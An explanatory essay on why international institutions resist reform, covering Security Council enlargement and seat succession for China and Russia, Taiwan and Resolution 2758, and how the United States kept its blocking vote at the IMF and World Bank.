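The Security Council's membership has changed size once. By the early 1960s decolonisation had made the elected seats so scarce that states were splitting terms. The Assembly divided one two-year term beginning in 1965 between Jordan and Mali, according to the United Nations. In its resolution of 17 December 1963, reproduced by the UK Foreign Office (1966), the Assembly called the Council's composition "inequitable and unbalanced". The resolution raised the number of elected seats from six to ten and the majority needed for a decision from seven votes to nine. Five of the ten seats went to Africa and Asia, which had previously held two and shared a third with Eastern Europe.

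The Assembly adopted the enlargement by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), the transcript of an American hearing on whether to ratify, records that of the permanent members, the Soviet Union and France voted against, the United States and Britain abstained, and only China voted in favour. Yet all five had ratified by 31 August 1965, when the enlargement took effect, according to the United Nations (1966). The Assembly had asked members to ratify by 1 September.

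President Johnson gave the Senate several reasons for now accepting the amendments, among them that African and Asian states had grown from 13 of 51 UN members to 61 of 114. He also assured senators that the amendments "fully protect the basic interests" of the permanent members, who kept their seats and vetoes. With four more elected members, the Council could outvote a permanent member more easily, but it still could not override a veto. Refusing would probably have hurt the permanent members more, because both superpowers were courting the new states and whichever held out would have been the one that kept them off the Council. This would explain why the Soviet Union, after voting no, was the first of the five to ratify, though the hearing does not settle its motives.

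In voting terms, the elected members mostly gained when the ratio of permanent to elected members moved from 5:6 to 5:10. The five permanent members used to need two elected members to pass a resolution and now need four. Six elected members could never reach the required seven votes alone, whereas ten can reach the nine now required. In October 2026 India's ambassador, P. Harish, argued that the change had strengthened the permanent members, according to The New Indian Express' *India says new permanent UN Security Council members without veto will be 'second-class'*. He is right only in the sense that the veto remained the decisive privilege and twice as many Council seats now lack it as have it.

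The episode shows that a large majority in the Assembly can win over reluctant permanent members when those members' own rights are not at stake. Whether a majority could do the same on the veto is untested, because no later plan to reform the Council has reached a vote.

### Plans that never reached a vote

Germany and Japan began pressing for permanent seats in the early 1990s, citing how much they paid into the UN budget. In 1993 the Assembly set up a working group on the Council's membership. According to Эксперт, diplomats came to call the talks a perpetual motion machine.

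In March 1997 the Assembly's president, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, proposed enlarging the Council to 24 members. His plan added five permanent members without a veto (two from industrialised countries and one each from Africa, Asia and Latin America) and four elected members. Razali wanted the Assembly to adopt the plan in stages, ending with a formal Charter amendment. Italy led a group of states that expected to lose by the plan, and they objected that the early stages would need only two-thirds of those present and voting. In November 1998 they secured a resolution requiring two-thirds of all members for any decision on the subject, which ended the plan's chances.

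In 2005 the Assembly had three rival drafts before it. The G4 (India, Brazil, Germany and Japan) proposed six new permanent seats and four elected ones. The new permanent members would hold a veto but not use it until a review fifteen years later. The African Union proposed six new permanent seats and five elected ones, with the new permanent members holding a veto from the start. Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy and Pakistan, proposed ten new elected seats and no permanent ones. The G4 needed African votes and tried to merge its draft with the African Union's, but the two sides could not agree on the veto. The Assembly did not vote on any of the drafts.

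Since 2009 the question has been in "intergovernmental negotiations", an annual round of meetings open to every UN member. The negotiators work by consensus and have never had an agreed text to amend. *General Assembly Hears Renewed Appeals for Substantive Security Council Reform*, a UN record of the Assembly's 2022 debate, quotes a Brazilian delegate who compared continuing this way to asking the Titanic's orchestra to keep playing. The blocs' positions have changed only slightly since 2005.

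| Bloc | New seats it wants | Veto for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|
| G4: India, Brazil, Germany, Japan | Permanent and elected seats, with permanent ones for themselves and for Africa | Yes, with a pledge not to use it for 15 years, pending a review |
| Uniting for Consensus, led by Italy and Pakistan | Nine longer-term elected seats and two ordinary ones, and no new permanent members | None; Pakistan wants the veto abolished or severely restricted |
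| African Union | At least two permanent seats and five elected ones for Africa | Yes, for as long as the veto exists |

### Why the claimants block one another

Uniting for Consensus began in the 1990s as the "Coffee Club". Its members are mostly regional rivals of the G4. Pakistan opposes a permanent seat for India, Italy opposes one for Germany, and Argentina and Mexico oppose one for Brazil. Each prefers a Council with no new permanent members to one that adds its rival, so they lose nothing if the reform talks stall.

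The African states have a different grievance, which is that their continent has no permanent seat. Magome (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* that many African heads of state protested this again at the Assembly's opening debate in September 2026. Their common position dates from 2005, and TASS's *Russian diplomat calls for taking into account Africa’s position while reforming UNSC* reports that it demands at least two permanent seats with a veto. The position holds 54 governments together partly because it does not name the countries that would get the seats. It also makes compromise hard, because either a weaker offer or a choice of countries would split the bloc.

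Article 108 makes these quarrels decisive because an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the 193 members, or 129. If the 54 African members hold out, eleven more refusals will block a reform. Uniting for Consensus has about a dozen core members, so the two groups could together stop any amendment without help from the P5. The G4's ministers say that a majority of members support adding both permanent and elected seats, according to IANS's *G4 ministers express 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process* (2026), but a majority can be as few as 97 members, which is 32 short of the number required.

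The P5 also have incompatible positions on who should get a permanent seat. Britain has backed permanent seats for all of the G4 and for Africa. *Масса вето* (Севрюк and Костина, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, reports that Russia favours African and Asian states and opposes any more Western ones. This would rule out Germany and probably Japan. The United States supports two permanent African seats but without the veto, a condition the African Union rejects. An amendment has to satisfy all five, and it is doubtful that any list of new permanent members could.

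The P5's power to refuse ratification shapes what the claimants ask for, even though none of the five has had to use it against a Council reform. Razali left out a veto for newcomers, and the G4 offers to suspend its own for fifteen years, because neither could expect all five to ratify a plan that gave newcomers full equality. Claimants quarrel over whether to accept a seat without a veto only because the P5 can insist on that condition. At present, disagreement among the rival states is enough to block enlargement. Abolishing the veto would still need ratification by the P5 even if those states all agreed.

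### The debates of October 2026

The Assembly took up Council reform again on 22 October 2026. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that reform should correct the over-representation of developed countries and give priority to Africa, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He showed interest in rotating regional seats, which would give no country a new permanent place. He also opposed negotiating on a draft text before there was a clear consensus, setting timetables, dealing with the issues one at a time, and moving the talks to any other forum. These conditions make it very hard to begin bargaining, because members would have to reach a consensus before they could negotiate on a text.

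According to Business Standard's *New UNSC permanent members without veto would be 'second-class'*, India said on 26 October that permanent members without a veto would be "second-class" and would leave the P5 in charge of decisions. It said that all permanent members must have the veto as long as it exists. Harish, speaking for India, also called the consensus rule in the negotiations a "disguised, de facto veto" and said that seventeen cycles of talks had produced no outcome. He wants a draft text with deadlines, which China had ruled out four days earlier.

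Pakistan replied to the G4's campaign in a separate Assembly debate the same day, held under a 2022 rule that requires a debate after each veto. Geo News (2026) reports that its delegate, Gul Qaiser Sarwani, said more permanent members and more vetoes would deepen inequalities and make paralysis more likely, and that "the problems cannot be the solution". He proposed more elected members and a higher threshold for decisions, so that elected states could use their numbers to check the P5. India and Pakistan share a complaint about the veto but would vote against each other's remedies.

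The G4's ministers had said in September they were willing to take the question to other forums. In a decision transcribed by the United Nations, the Assembly had left the drafting of a "consolidated model" for some point "in the future". Further meetings are due in December, and Izvestia ran a headline promising first agreements by the end of the year. China opposes a text and a timetable, so any agreement that soon is likely to be about how to continue the talks.

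## Who keeps a permanent seat when the state that holds it changes?

Two of the five permanent seats have changed hands, but Article 23 still names the previous holders. In 1971 the communist government in Beijing took over the Chinese seat from the nationalist government it had driven off the mainland. In 1991 Russia took over the seat of the Soviet Union, which was breaking up.

### Governments, continuing states and successor states

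International law treats a state as a legal person that can sign treaties and join organisations. A revolution changes the government but not the legal person, so Iran did not have to rejoin the UN after 1979. When a state breaks up, one of the pieces may count as the old state with less land, called a *continuing state*, and keep its memberships and treaties. If none does, every piece is a new *successor state* and has to apply for membership.

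The UN first faced the problem in 1947, when British India became India and Pakistan. Under a partition agreement, India kept the founding membership, and Pakistan applied and joined that September. The Assembly's legal committee then set out the general principle that a member does not lose its place because its constitution or borders change, but a new state must apply even if its territory used to belong to a member. It added that members should judge each case on its merits, which left them ample room to decide on political grounds.

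### China: two governments and one seat

Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic of China on 1 October 1949, and Chiang Kai-shek's nationalist government retreated to Taiwan. Both governments claimed to represent the whole of China, so the UN had to decide which would hold China's seat, and the government in Taipei held it for 22 years.

At first the United States and its allies kept the question from coming to a vote. Every year from 1951 to 1960 the Assembly agreed to postpone it, by margins that shrank to 42 votes to 34 in 1960. Dozens of new Asian and African states were joining, and Vedomosti's *Два Китая* (2026) explains that they had no earlier ties to Chiang's party and saw the government that controlled the mainland as the more logical representative.

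Washington changed its method in 1961, when the Assembly declared that any proposal to change China's representation was an "important question", which needs a two-thirds majority under Article 18. The declaration needed only a simple majority, so Taipei's supporters could protect its seat with just over half the votes, while Beijing's needed two-thirds to take it away. The Assembly renewed the declaration every year from 1965 to 1970. The UN General Assembly's *Representation of China in the United Nations* (1968) records 73 votes in favour and 47 against that year. In 1970 a majority voted to seat Beijing for the first time, by 51 to 49, but the proposal failed because it needed two-thirds.

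On 15 July 1971, seventeen states asked for the question to go on the agenda again. The same day President Nixon announced that he would visit China. The United States had by then given up on keeping Beijing out, and its new plan would have handed Beijing the permanent seat while letting Taipei stay in the Assembly. Albania and its co-sponsors proposed instead to seat Beijing and expel "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek". The United Nations records four votes on 25 October 1971:

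| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US motion to vote on its "important question" draft first | 61 | 53 | 15 | Adopted |
| Draft requiring two-thirds to deprive Taipei of representation | 55 | 59 | 15 | Rejected |
| US motion for a separate vote on the words expelling Chiang's representatives | 51 | 61 | 16 | Rejected |
| The Albanian draft, which became Resolution 2758 | 76 | 35 | 17 | Adopted |

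If three delegations had switched sides in the second vote, the "important question" draft would have passed and Resolution 2758 would have needed a two-thirds majority. The resolution met that threshold, with 76 of the 111 votes cast, or 68 per cent. Passing the draft might still have changed the outcome, because some delegations may have joined the winning side after seeing the earlier results.

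Before the final vote, Taipei's delegate called the rejection of the two-thirds rule a flagrant violation of the Charter's provisions on expelling members, and his delegation withdrew. Taipei could have vetoed its own expulsion in the Security Council, but the resolution's sponsors avoided this by treating the matter as a question of representation. On their account, China remained a member throughout, and the Assembly was only removing delegates who had no right to represent it. This also meant they did not need a Charter amendment, which Taipei could have refused to ratify.

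People's Daily's *联大第2758号决议权威不容撼动* (2026), an anniversary commentary, calls the outcome a historical necessity and credits the developing countries. They did supply most of the votes, but the narrow margin of 59 to 55 suggests the outcome was not inevitable. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger was also in Beijing that week preparing the president's visit, which probably weakened support for Taipei among wavering governments.

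### Russia: one claimant and no vote

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed that it was "ceasing its existence as a subject of international law". Eight days later the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced that Russia would keep the Soviet seat at the UN. In a memo that month, quoted in Global Issues' *Ukraine Challenges Legitimacy of Russia's UN Membership* (2022), the UN's Office of Legal Affairs noted that the Soviet Union was still a member for the time being and that the UN would have to work from whatever the republics arranged among themselves.

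On 21 December eleven republics met at Alma-Ata and confirmed that the Soviet Union would no longer exist. They also backed Russia's claim to its UN membership, including the permanent seat. On 24 December Yeltsin wrote to UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar that the Soviet membership "is being continued by the Russian Federation". The two Alma-Ata positions are hard to reconcile, since a state that has ceased to exist has no membership to continue. Had the other republics seceded one by one, Russia could have claimed to be what remained of the Soviet Union, and the legal argument would have been much simpler.

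If Russia was the same state under a new name, the Assembly and the Council had nothing to vote on. No one asked for a vote. Leiden Law Blog's *No, Russia cannot be removed from the UN Security Council* notes that no member objected, including Ukraine, which had held its own UN seat since 1945. Russia was the only claimant to the Soviet seat in 1991, unlike in 1971, when two governments competed for China's seat.

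The Western permanent members also wanted to avoid a debate. "The less said the better," a US official said that December. According to the American Bar Association's *How did the Soviet Union's permanent seat end up in the hands*, the Western members feared that any doubt about the seat would encourage plans to reform the Council. Britain and France resisted giving it to a commonwealth of former Soviet republics because that might have prompted calls for a single "Euro-seat" to replace their own two.

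### Where the UN refused continuity or nobody claimed it

Yugoslavia broke up at almost the same time. In April 1992 Serbia and Montenegro formed a new federation and claimed that it continued the old one. The Security Council concluded in September that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and that the new federation could not automatically continue the old one's UN membership. The General Assembly agreed and barred the federation from the Assembly's work until it applied for membership. The federation applied only after its president, Slobodan Milošević, fell from power, and it joined in November 2000.

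| Break-up | Main heir's share of the old population | Position of the other parts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British India, 1947 | India, about four-fifths | Pakistan accepted the arrangement. | India kept the membership and Pakistan applied. |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Russia, about half | Ten other republics backed Russia at Alma-Ata. | Russia kept the membership and the permanent seat. |
| Yugoslavia, 1992 | Serbia and Montenegro, about 44 per cent | The other republics objected. | The UN refused the claim. |
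| Czechoslovakia, 1992 | Czech Republic, about two-thirds | Both parts agreed to apply. | Both joined as new members in January 1993. |

Leiden Law Blog cites a standard textbook for the view that the larger part of a divided state usually keeps its memberships. The Czech case shows that size isn't enough, and agreement among the parts fits all four cases better. But agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the UN was already imposing sanctions on Belgrade over the war in Bosnia and had little wish to help it. Belgrade also had no veto, whereas whoever held the Soviet seat could have vetoed a similar finding against Russia.

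### Law, weapons or convenience?

The law explains well why Beijing got China's seat, but not why this happened only in 1971. Beijing's legal claim was just as good in 1950, but the Assembly's membership and American policy changed in between. The law allowed more than one answer for Russia. Opinio Juris' *No, Russia Can (Still) Not be Removed From the UN Security Council* (2023), which defends Russia's title to the seat, concedes that there was a choice in 1991 but argues that no other choice was reasonable.

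Nuclear weapons explain less about who keeps a seat than one might expect. Beijing tested its first bomb in 1964 but did not get China's seat until 1971, and Taipei held it until then without ever having a bomb. In 1991, Soviet warheads were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia, so other governments had good reason to want a single heir to Soviet arms agreements. That favoured treating one state, probably Russia, as the continuation of the Soviet Union. But India had kept its UN membership in 1947 without nuclear weapons, so Russia might well have kept the Soviet membership without them.

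Convenience is the best-documented explanation for Russia taking over the Soviet seat in 1991. It is a poor explanation for China's seat before 1971, when a transfer to Beijing would have been very inconvenient for the United States, the most powerful member. It fits the 1971 transfer better, since Britain, France and the Soviet Union voted for Resolution 2758, and the American plan would also have given Beijing the permanent seat. Both transfers left the other permanent members' privileges unchanged. An empty seat would have been riskier for them, because the Charter doesn't say how vetoes or amendments work when one of the five is missing.

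Permanent seats survived a change of regime in China, a change of ideology in both China and Russia and, if the Alma-Ata declaration is taken literally, the end of the Soviet state. But neither case shows what would happen if several parts of a broken-up permanent member claimed its seat.

### Ukraine's challenge to Russia's seat

Ukraine now argues that Russia never became a UN member. Under Article 4 of the Charter, the Assembly admits new members on the Council's recommendation, and neither body voted on admitting Russia. Ukraine's ambassador said in 2022 that Russia's membership was "not legitimate" for this reason, according to RTÉ. Digi24's *Ucraina cere ca Rusia să rămână fără statutul de membru permanent* (2026) reports that his successor called in May 2026 for a political and legal mechanism to end Russia's status as a permanent member.

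The most detailed plan comes from a group that includes Volodymyr Yelchenko, a former Ukrainian ambassador to the UN. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine has developed a plan* summarises an October 2026 Foreign Policy article about it. The group wants the Assembly to take up Russia's status, perhaps next year, and refer it to the Credentials Committee, which checks delegates' papers. Russia, China and the United States all sit on that nine-member committee, but the Assembly, where no state has a veto, could still vote on the matter.

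According to 24 Канал (2026), Yelchenko says the UN froze Hungary's credentials after the Soviet invasion of 1956 and thinks a similar step would keep Russian diplomats out of meetings. But the General Assembly only declined to rule on the credentials, and Hungary's delegates kept their seats. South Africa is a closer parallel, because the Assembly rejected its credentials in 1974 and shut it out for twenty years. South Africa remained a UN member, however, and could still address the Security Council. The Council checks its own members' credentials, so Russia could similarly be shut out of the Assembly and keep its veto.

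In *Expelling Russia from the UN Security Council*, the international lawyer Thomas Grant proposes that the Council itself act. A former American prosecutor explained the proposal at a New York conference on 1 December 2026 (Voice of America, Ukrainian service, 2026). Ukraine would claim the Soviet seat before the Council as a founding member of the UN and one of the Soviet Union's successors. The former prosecutor expected both countries' delegates to sit while the UN examined their credentials. But the Council's rules let a delegate whose credentials are in dispute keep his seat until the Council decides, so Russia would stay, and it would surely insist that the decision was subject to its veto.

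Ukraine's own record seriously weakens the case against Russia's claim to the Soviet seat. Ukraine supported that claim at Alma-Ata, partly so that Russia would take on the Soviet debt. In 2022 it sued Russia under the Genocide Convention, which the Soviet Union had ratified, at the International Court of Justice, to which Russia belongs through its UN membership. Yelchenko also argues from the wording of Article 23, but the same argument would rule out the People's Republic of China, which the article doesn't name either.

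Ukrainian politicians are still challenging Russia's seat. Mykola Stefanchuk, a member of parliament, told Ukrinform (2026) that Ukraine was not asking the UN to expel Russia, because expulsion would imply that Russia had been a member. The plan's backers accept that it will probably fail, but hope that a debate will at least force governments to take a position. Some diplomats sympathetic to Kyiv worry that a public defeat would waste goodwill that Ukraine needs for other things. Ukraine's objection to how governments settled the matter in 1991 is reasonable, but it is unlikely to succeed because nearly everyone has treated Russia as a member for 35 years.

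### What did Resolution 2758 decide about Taiwan?

Beijing holds that Resolution 2758 settled Taiwan's status at the UN for good. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Taiwan "has never been a country and will never become one", according to Global Times' *Lai authorities' distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026). People's Daily argues that 1949 was a change of government within one state, so the new government inherited China's UN rights and all of its territory, including Taiwan. A Chinese embassy statement in Axadle's *China's Embassy in Somalia Rejects Taiwan Statement on U.N. Resolution 2758* points out that later UN documents use the name "Taiwan, Province of China" for the island.

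Taiwan's foreign ministry replied the same month that the resolution does not mention Taiwan, confirm that it belongs to China or authorise Beijing to represent its people (UDN, *外交部：2758號決議未提及台灣 聯合國勿配合中國*). The ministry says the executives or legislatures of the United States, Japan, Britain and the European Union, among others, have publicly rejected Beijing's reading.

The text of Resolution 2758 favours Taipei's reading, because it identifies the lawful representatives of China but does not define China's borders. Beijing's reading draws on its view of 1949 and on what UN officials did after 1971. People's Daily is right that the Assembly left Taipei no separate seat. But in 1971 Taipei was claiming to be the government of all China, so the vote on its representatives did not settle whether Taiwan could later join under its own name. Taiwan applied to do so in 2007, and the UN Secretariat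 returned the application, citing the resolution. If the application had gone forward, it would have needed a Security Council recommendation, which Beijing could have vetoed.

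## Why did voting power at the IMF and World Bank outlast the monetary system they were built to run?

Members can recalculate voting shares at the IMF and the World Bank every five years, whereas a permanent seat on the UN Security Council cannot be split among successors. The shares could have kept up with the world economy, but they have changed only slowly. The United States has had enough votes to block major changes in both bodies since they opened, even though the exchange-rate system that governments founded the IMF to run ended in the early 1970s.

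### What Bretton Woods set up

The 1944 agreement tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold. Each IMF member declared a par value for its currency and kept the market rate within one per cent of it. A member could make a large change in its par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, never defined. The US Treasury sold gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce. A country short of foreign currency could borrow from the IMF while it corrected its balance of payments, instead of devaluing or restricting imports as many had done in the 1930s. The World Bank had no part in managing exchange rates.

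The agreement grew out of two rival plans. John Maynard Keynes, the economist advising the British Treasury, proposed a clearing union in which central banks would settle accounts in a new international unit, the bancor. Countries in deficit could have run overdrafts totaling up to $26 billion with no money paid in first, and countries with large surpluses would have paid charges, not only those in deficit. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury proposed a fund of at least $5 billion that members would pay into in advance. Britain expected deficits after the war and the United States expected surpluses, so each plan suited its author's country. The two men agreed on a good deal, and Breen notes in a handbook chapter on the IMF that neither wanted to return to the old gold standard. The conference adopted something close to White's plan, with subscriptions of $8.8 billion.

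Each member's subscription, or quota, set its borrowing limit and most of its votes. In 1943 White asked Raymond Mikesell, a Treasury economist, for a formula that would put the United States first, Britain at about half the American figure, the Soviet Union just behind Britain, and China fourth. Mikesell later recalled that he found a mix of national income, gold reserves and trade that came close to these targets. Delegates then bargained over the results. *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* (Gianaris, 1990) quotes a description of the first quotas as "ad hoc" and based on each nation's political power. The United States received a quota of $2,750 million, Britain $1,300 million, the Soviet Union (which never joined) $1,200 million, China $550 million and France $450 million.

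White also wanted many decisions to need 80 per cent of the votes, so that the United States could block those it disliked. Keynes preferred simple majorities, which would have left Britain freer to act, though he thought an organisation that voted on everything would soon break down. They compromised on special majorities, with thresholds above one half, for certain decisions only. The United States began with about 33 per cent of the votes at the IMF and 35 per cent at the Bank, and Britain with about half as many.

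### How a minority can block

Each IMF member originally had 250 basic votes plus one vote for each $100,000 of its quota. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* set Bolivia's quota at $10 million, which gave it 350 votes. The United States had 27,750. Quotas are now measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), which the IMF values from a basket of five currencies, and members get one vote for each SDR 100,000 (Merling 2023).

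Basic votes lost importance because quotas kept growing while each member's 250 basic votes stayed the same. The Bank has a similar system, and its basic votes fell from more than 10 per cent of all votes to 2.8 per cent, according to *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with Bank officials. Reforms agreed in 2008 partly reversed the decline. Basic votes at the IMF now make up a fixed 5.5 per cent of the total.

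Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but the boards of both bodies rarely vote. Gianaris counts 30 formal votes at the IMF up to mid-1971, 25 of them by 1953. The chair looks for consensus, but everyone in the room knows how many votes each speaker has. According to an IMF table of special majorities, setting the interest rate on SDRs takes 70 per cent of all votes, while creating new SDRs, expelling a member or amending the Articles takes 85 per cent. Any change in quotas also needs 85 per cent.

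If a decision needs 85 per cent of all votes, a member with 16.5 per cent can block it alone, because the other members together have only 83.5 per cent. Any share above 15 per cent would be enough. At a threshold of 80 per cent, a member would need more than 20 per cent. As with amendments to the UN Charter, staying away has the same effect as voting no.

Smaller members can also block a decision together. Japan, China and Germany have about 17.5 per cent of IMF votes. The five original BRICS members (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have about 14 per cent, just too little to block a decision, but the eleven countries now in the group have about 19. They could stop a change in quotas but could not pass one without the United States.

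### How the pegged system ended

The United States could keep its promise to sell gold only while few foreign governments used it. During the 1960s the dollars held abroad came to exceed the gold that backed them, and some governments, France above all, exchanged theirs for gold. President Nixon suspended gold sales on 15 August 1971. Governments agreed on new par values that December, but the main currencies were floating by March 1973.

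The IMF still had a pool of money and a staff that knew its members' finances. It lent to countries hit by the rise in oil prices after 1973, then to indebted developing countries in the 1980s and to Eastern Europe as it moved from central planning to markets. The Bank had already shifted from rebuilding Europe to lending to poorer countries.

The voting system survived partly because it had never depended on fixed exchange rates. Votes were based on members' subscriptions, which could finance rescue loans as easily as the defence of a par value. However, floating was technically a breach of the Articles, so members needed an amendment to make it legal. Amendments then required 80 per cent of the votes, and the United States still had more than 20 per cent, so it could block any amendment and set conditions for its support.

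### How the United States kept its veto

The original Articles, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required a four-fifths majority to change quotas or amend the Articles, and no member's quota could change without its consent. A country whose share of the votes fell below 20 per cent would therefore lose its veto unless the threshold had been raised first.

The 85 per cent majority entered the Articles in 1969 as the requirement for general quota increases and the creation of SDRs, largely because the six members of the European Economic Community wanted a joint veto. The United States took it up later, in the negotiations over floating exchange rates. According to Gianaris, it agreed to let its quota fall below 20 per cent to make room for the oil exporters, but only after the others accepted the 85 per cent rule for about thirty kinds of decision. The amendment that legalised floating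 took effect in April 1978 and also raised the threshold for future amendments to 85 per cent.

The Bank followed eleven years later, raising its amendment threshold from 80 to 85 per cent on 16 February 1989 (World Bank, *Articles of Agreement*). By 1990 the American share of votes at the Bank was about 17 per cent, enough to block an amendment under the new rule but not the old one. Congress has also authorised the same step at the Bank's private-sector affiliate (*22 U.S.C. § 282n*).

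The United States needed other members' consent to raise these thresholds. They agreed because they were gaining votes in exchange, and because a higher threshold made it easier for them to block decisions too. The resulting American veto is nearly as secure as one in the UN Charter, since 85 per cent approval would be needed either to take the United States below 15 per cent of IMF votes or to lower the threshold. But the United States keeps its veto only if it keeps up its subscription, whereas the P5 keep theirs whatever they pay.

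Lesser privileges that depended on shares have lapsed. The IMF's five largest subscribers used to appoint their own directors to its board, and India was one of them because the Soviet Union had stayed out. India lost that right around 1970, when Japan's quota overtook its own.

### Votes and output today

The table compares voting shares with shares of world output in 2025. All figures are rounded. Purchasing-power figures adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, which makes their economies look larger.

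| Country | IMF votes (%) | World Bank votes (%) | Output at market exchange rates (%) | Output at purchasing power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | 16 | 26 | 14.8 |
| Japan | 6.1 | 7 | 4 | 3.3 |
| China | 6.1 | 6 | 17 | 19.6 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| France | 4.0 | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| India | 2.6 | 3 | 4 | 8.5 |

China's voting share is far below its economic weight, whether measured at market rates or purchasing power. The US share is below its economic weight at market rates and slightly above it at purchasing power. Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, an opinionated Bulgarian commentary, argues that Washington would lose its veto if quotas were based on real economic weight. This is true only if economic weight is measured by purchasing power alone.

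The IMF's quota formula gives output a weight of 50 per cent, openness to trade and finance 30, variability of foreign earnings 15 and reserves 5. It measures output by a blend of 60 per cent market rates and 40 per cent purchasing power, according to an IMF (2010) quota table. If quotas followed this measure of output alone, the United States would have about 22 per cent and China about 18, before the formula's adjustment in favour of smaller economies. China would then probably have a veto as well, which would matter far more to the other members than a small change in the American share.

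### The reform that waited five years

In October 2010 the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to double IMF quotas and shift votes toward fast-growing developing countries, according to the IMF's *G20 Agreement on Quotas and Governance*. The IMF's governors approved the package that December. The package included an amendment to the Articles, so it needed acceptance by 113 members with 85 per cent of the votes.

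The US Congress did not approve the IMF's quota reform until December 2015. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* lists 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes as having accepted it by 21 January 2016, and the reform took effect five days later. The United States held nearly 17 per cent of the votes, so the other 148 members had only about 77 per cent, too little to pass it. The reform moved China's quota from sixth to third, but the American voting share fell only slightly and stayed above 15 per cent, enough to keep its veto. Congress therefore delayed mostly because of doubts about money and about the IMF itself, not to defend the veto, and the high threshold let those doubts hold up every other member.

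The IMF has not redistributed votes since. Its next quota review ended in 2020 without any increase. The sixteenth, which governors approved in December 2023, would raise every quota by half and leave shares as they are. It would give the IMF more money of its own to lend. In 2023, quotas supplied only $452 billion of its roughly $1 trillion lending capacity, according to Merling. Even this increase needs American consent. It was not yet in force in April 2026, and the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said she was optimistic that Congress would approve it (Fitzgerald 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*).

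The harder bargaining is over the seventeenth review, due in 2028. *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph, 2024) describes it as the first chance since 2010 to change vote shares substantially, and names American and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as a main obstacle. Brazil wants concrete progress, but the sixteenth review has to be finished first, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026). At the IMF's October 2026 meetings in Bangkok, the governor of China's central bank called for firm deadlines and an immediate look at the formula, Pogled.info reports. Members have not agreed on a new formula or new shares.

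### The World Bank's shares

The Bank moved a little sooner than the IMF. In 2008 and 2010, its governors shifted a total of 4.59 percentage points of the votes to developing and transition countries, a category that included South Korea and Singapore. The 2010 change raised China's share from 2.77 to 4.42 per cent, the third largest, according to Common Dreams (2010). High-income countries kept over 60 per cent of the votes across the Bank and its affiliates.

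The governors also promised a review every five years, but the reviews have achieved little. The 2015 review led in 2018 to a formula that gives output a weight of 80 per cent and contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries 20 per cent. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors both bodies, says in *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) that neither this nor the 2020 review meaningfully altered the balance of power. In December 2025 the group was still treating the 2025 review as an open negotiation. Vestergaard and Wade ask why India has fewer votes than Britain or France when its economy is larger than theirs combined. That comparison holds only at purchasing power parity, but India's economy is now larger than either of theirs at market exchange rates too.

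Unlike the IMF, the Bank also gives each member the right to buy enough shares to keep its percentage of the total when it raises new capital. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* require every member to accept any amendment to that right, so even the smallest could block its removal. The Bank can still offer new shares to only some countries, as it did six times before 2008, but only if the others agree not to use this right. European governments, Japan and the United States have been reluctant to agree, for reasons ranging from national standing to rivalry with China.

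### Who runs the two bodies

By an unwritten agreement dating from the 1940s, a European heads the IMF and an American heads the World Bank. Neither institution's founding treaty mentions its leader's nationality. The Bank's president has always been a US citizen, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The BRICS finance ministers called the arrangement an "anachronistic post-World War II gentlemen's agreement" in a statement quoted in TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms*.

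In April 2026 the IMF's ministerial committee adopted the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which call for an "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent" choice of managing director. Observers who consider this a breakthrough may be too hopeful. They reason, according to *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (Ekeghe 2026), that the committee works by consensus, so Europe and the United States must have accepted the wording. But the IMF's board had used much the same words about earlier selections, and a European won each time. The United States, the EU's members, Britain and Japan together have slightly more than half the votes, enough to keep the custom of choosing a European without any rule.

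### Why some institutions adjust faster

In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked fifth in IMF votes. It campaigned for more votes at both the IMF and the World Bank during the 1980s and threatened to withhold money if it did not get them. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place at the IMF until the early 1990s.

Political scientist Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* attributes the difference between the two institutions to how much competition each faces. Governments can give or seek development aid through many other channels, so a member unhappy with the World Bank can credibly threaten to take its money elsewhere, and the other members have a reason to give it more votes. The IMF is much harder to replace, because a crisis lender needs a great deal of money at short notice, access to sensitive information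 about borrowers, and enough members to give it political cover when it imposes unpopular conditions. Unhappy members have few alternatives, so the others can refuse them more votes without making the IMF irrelevant. Lipscy also describes a "World War II effect", in which Germany, Italy and Japan have long had smaller shares of IMF votes than of world output.

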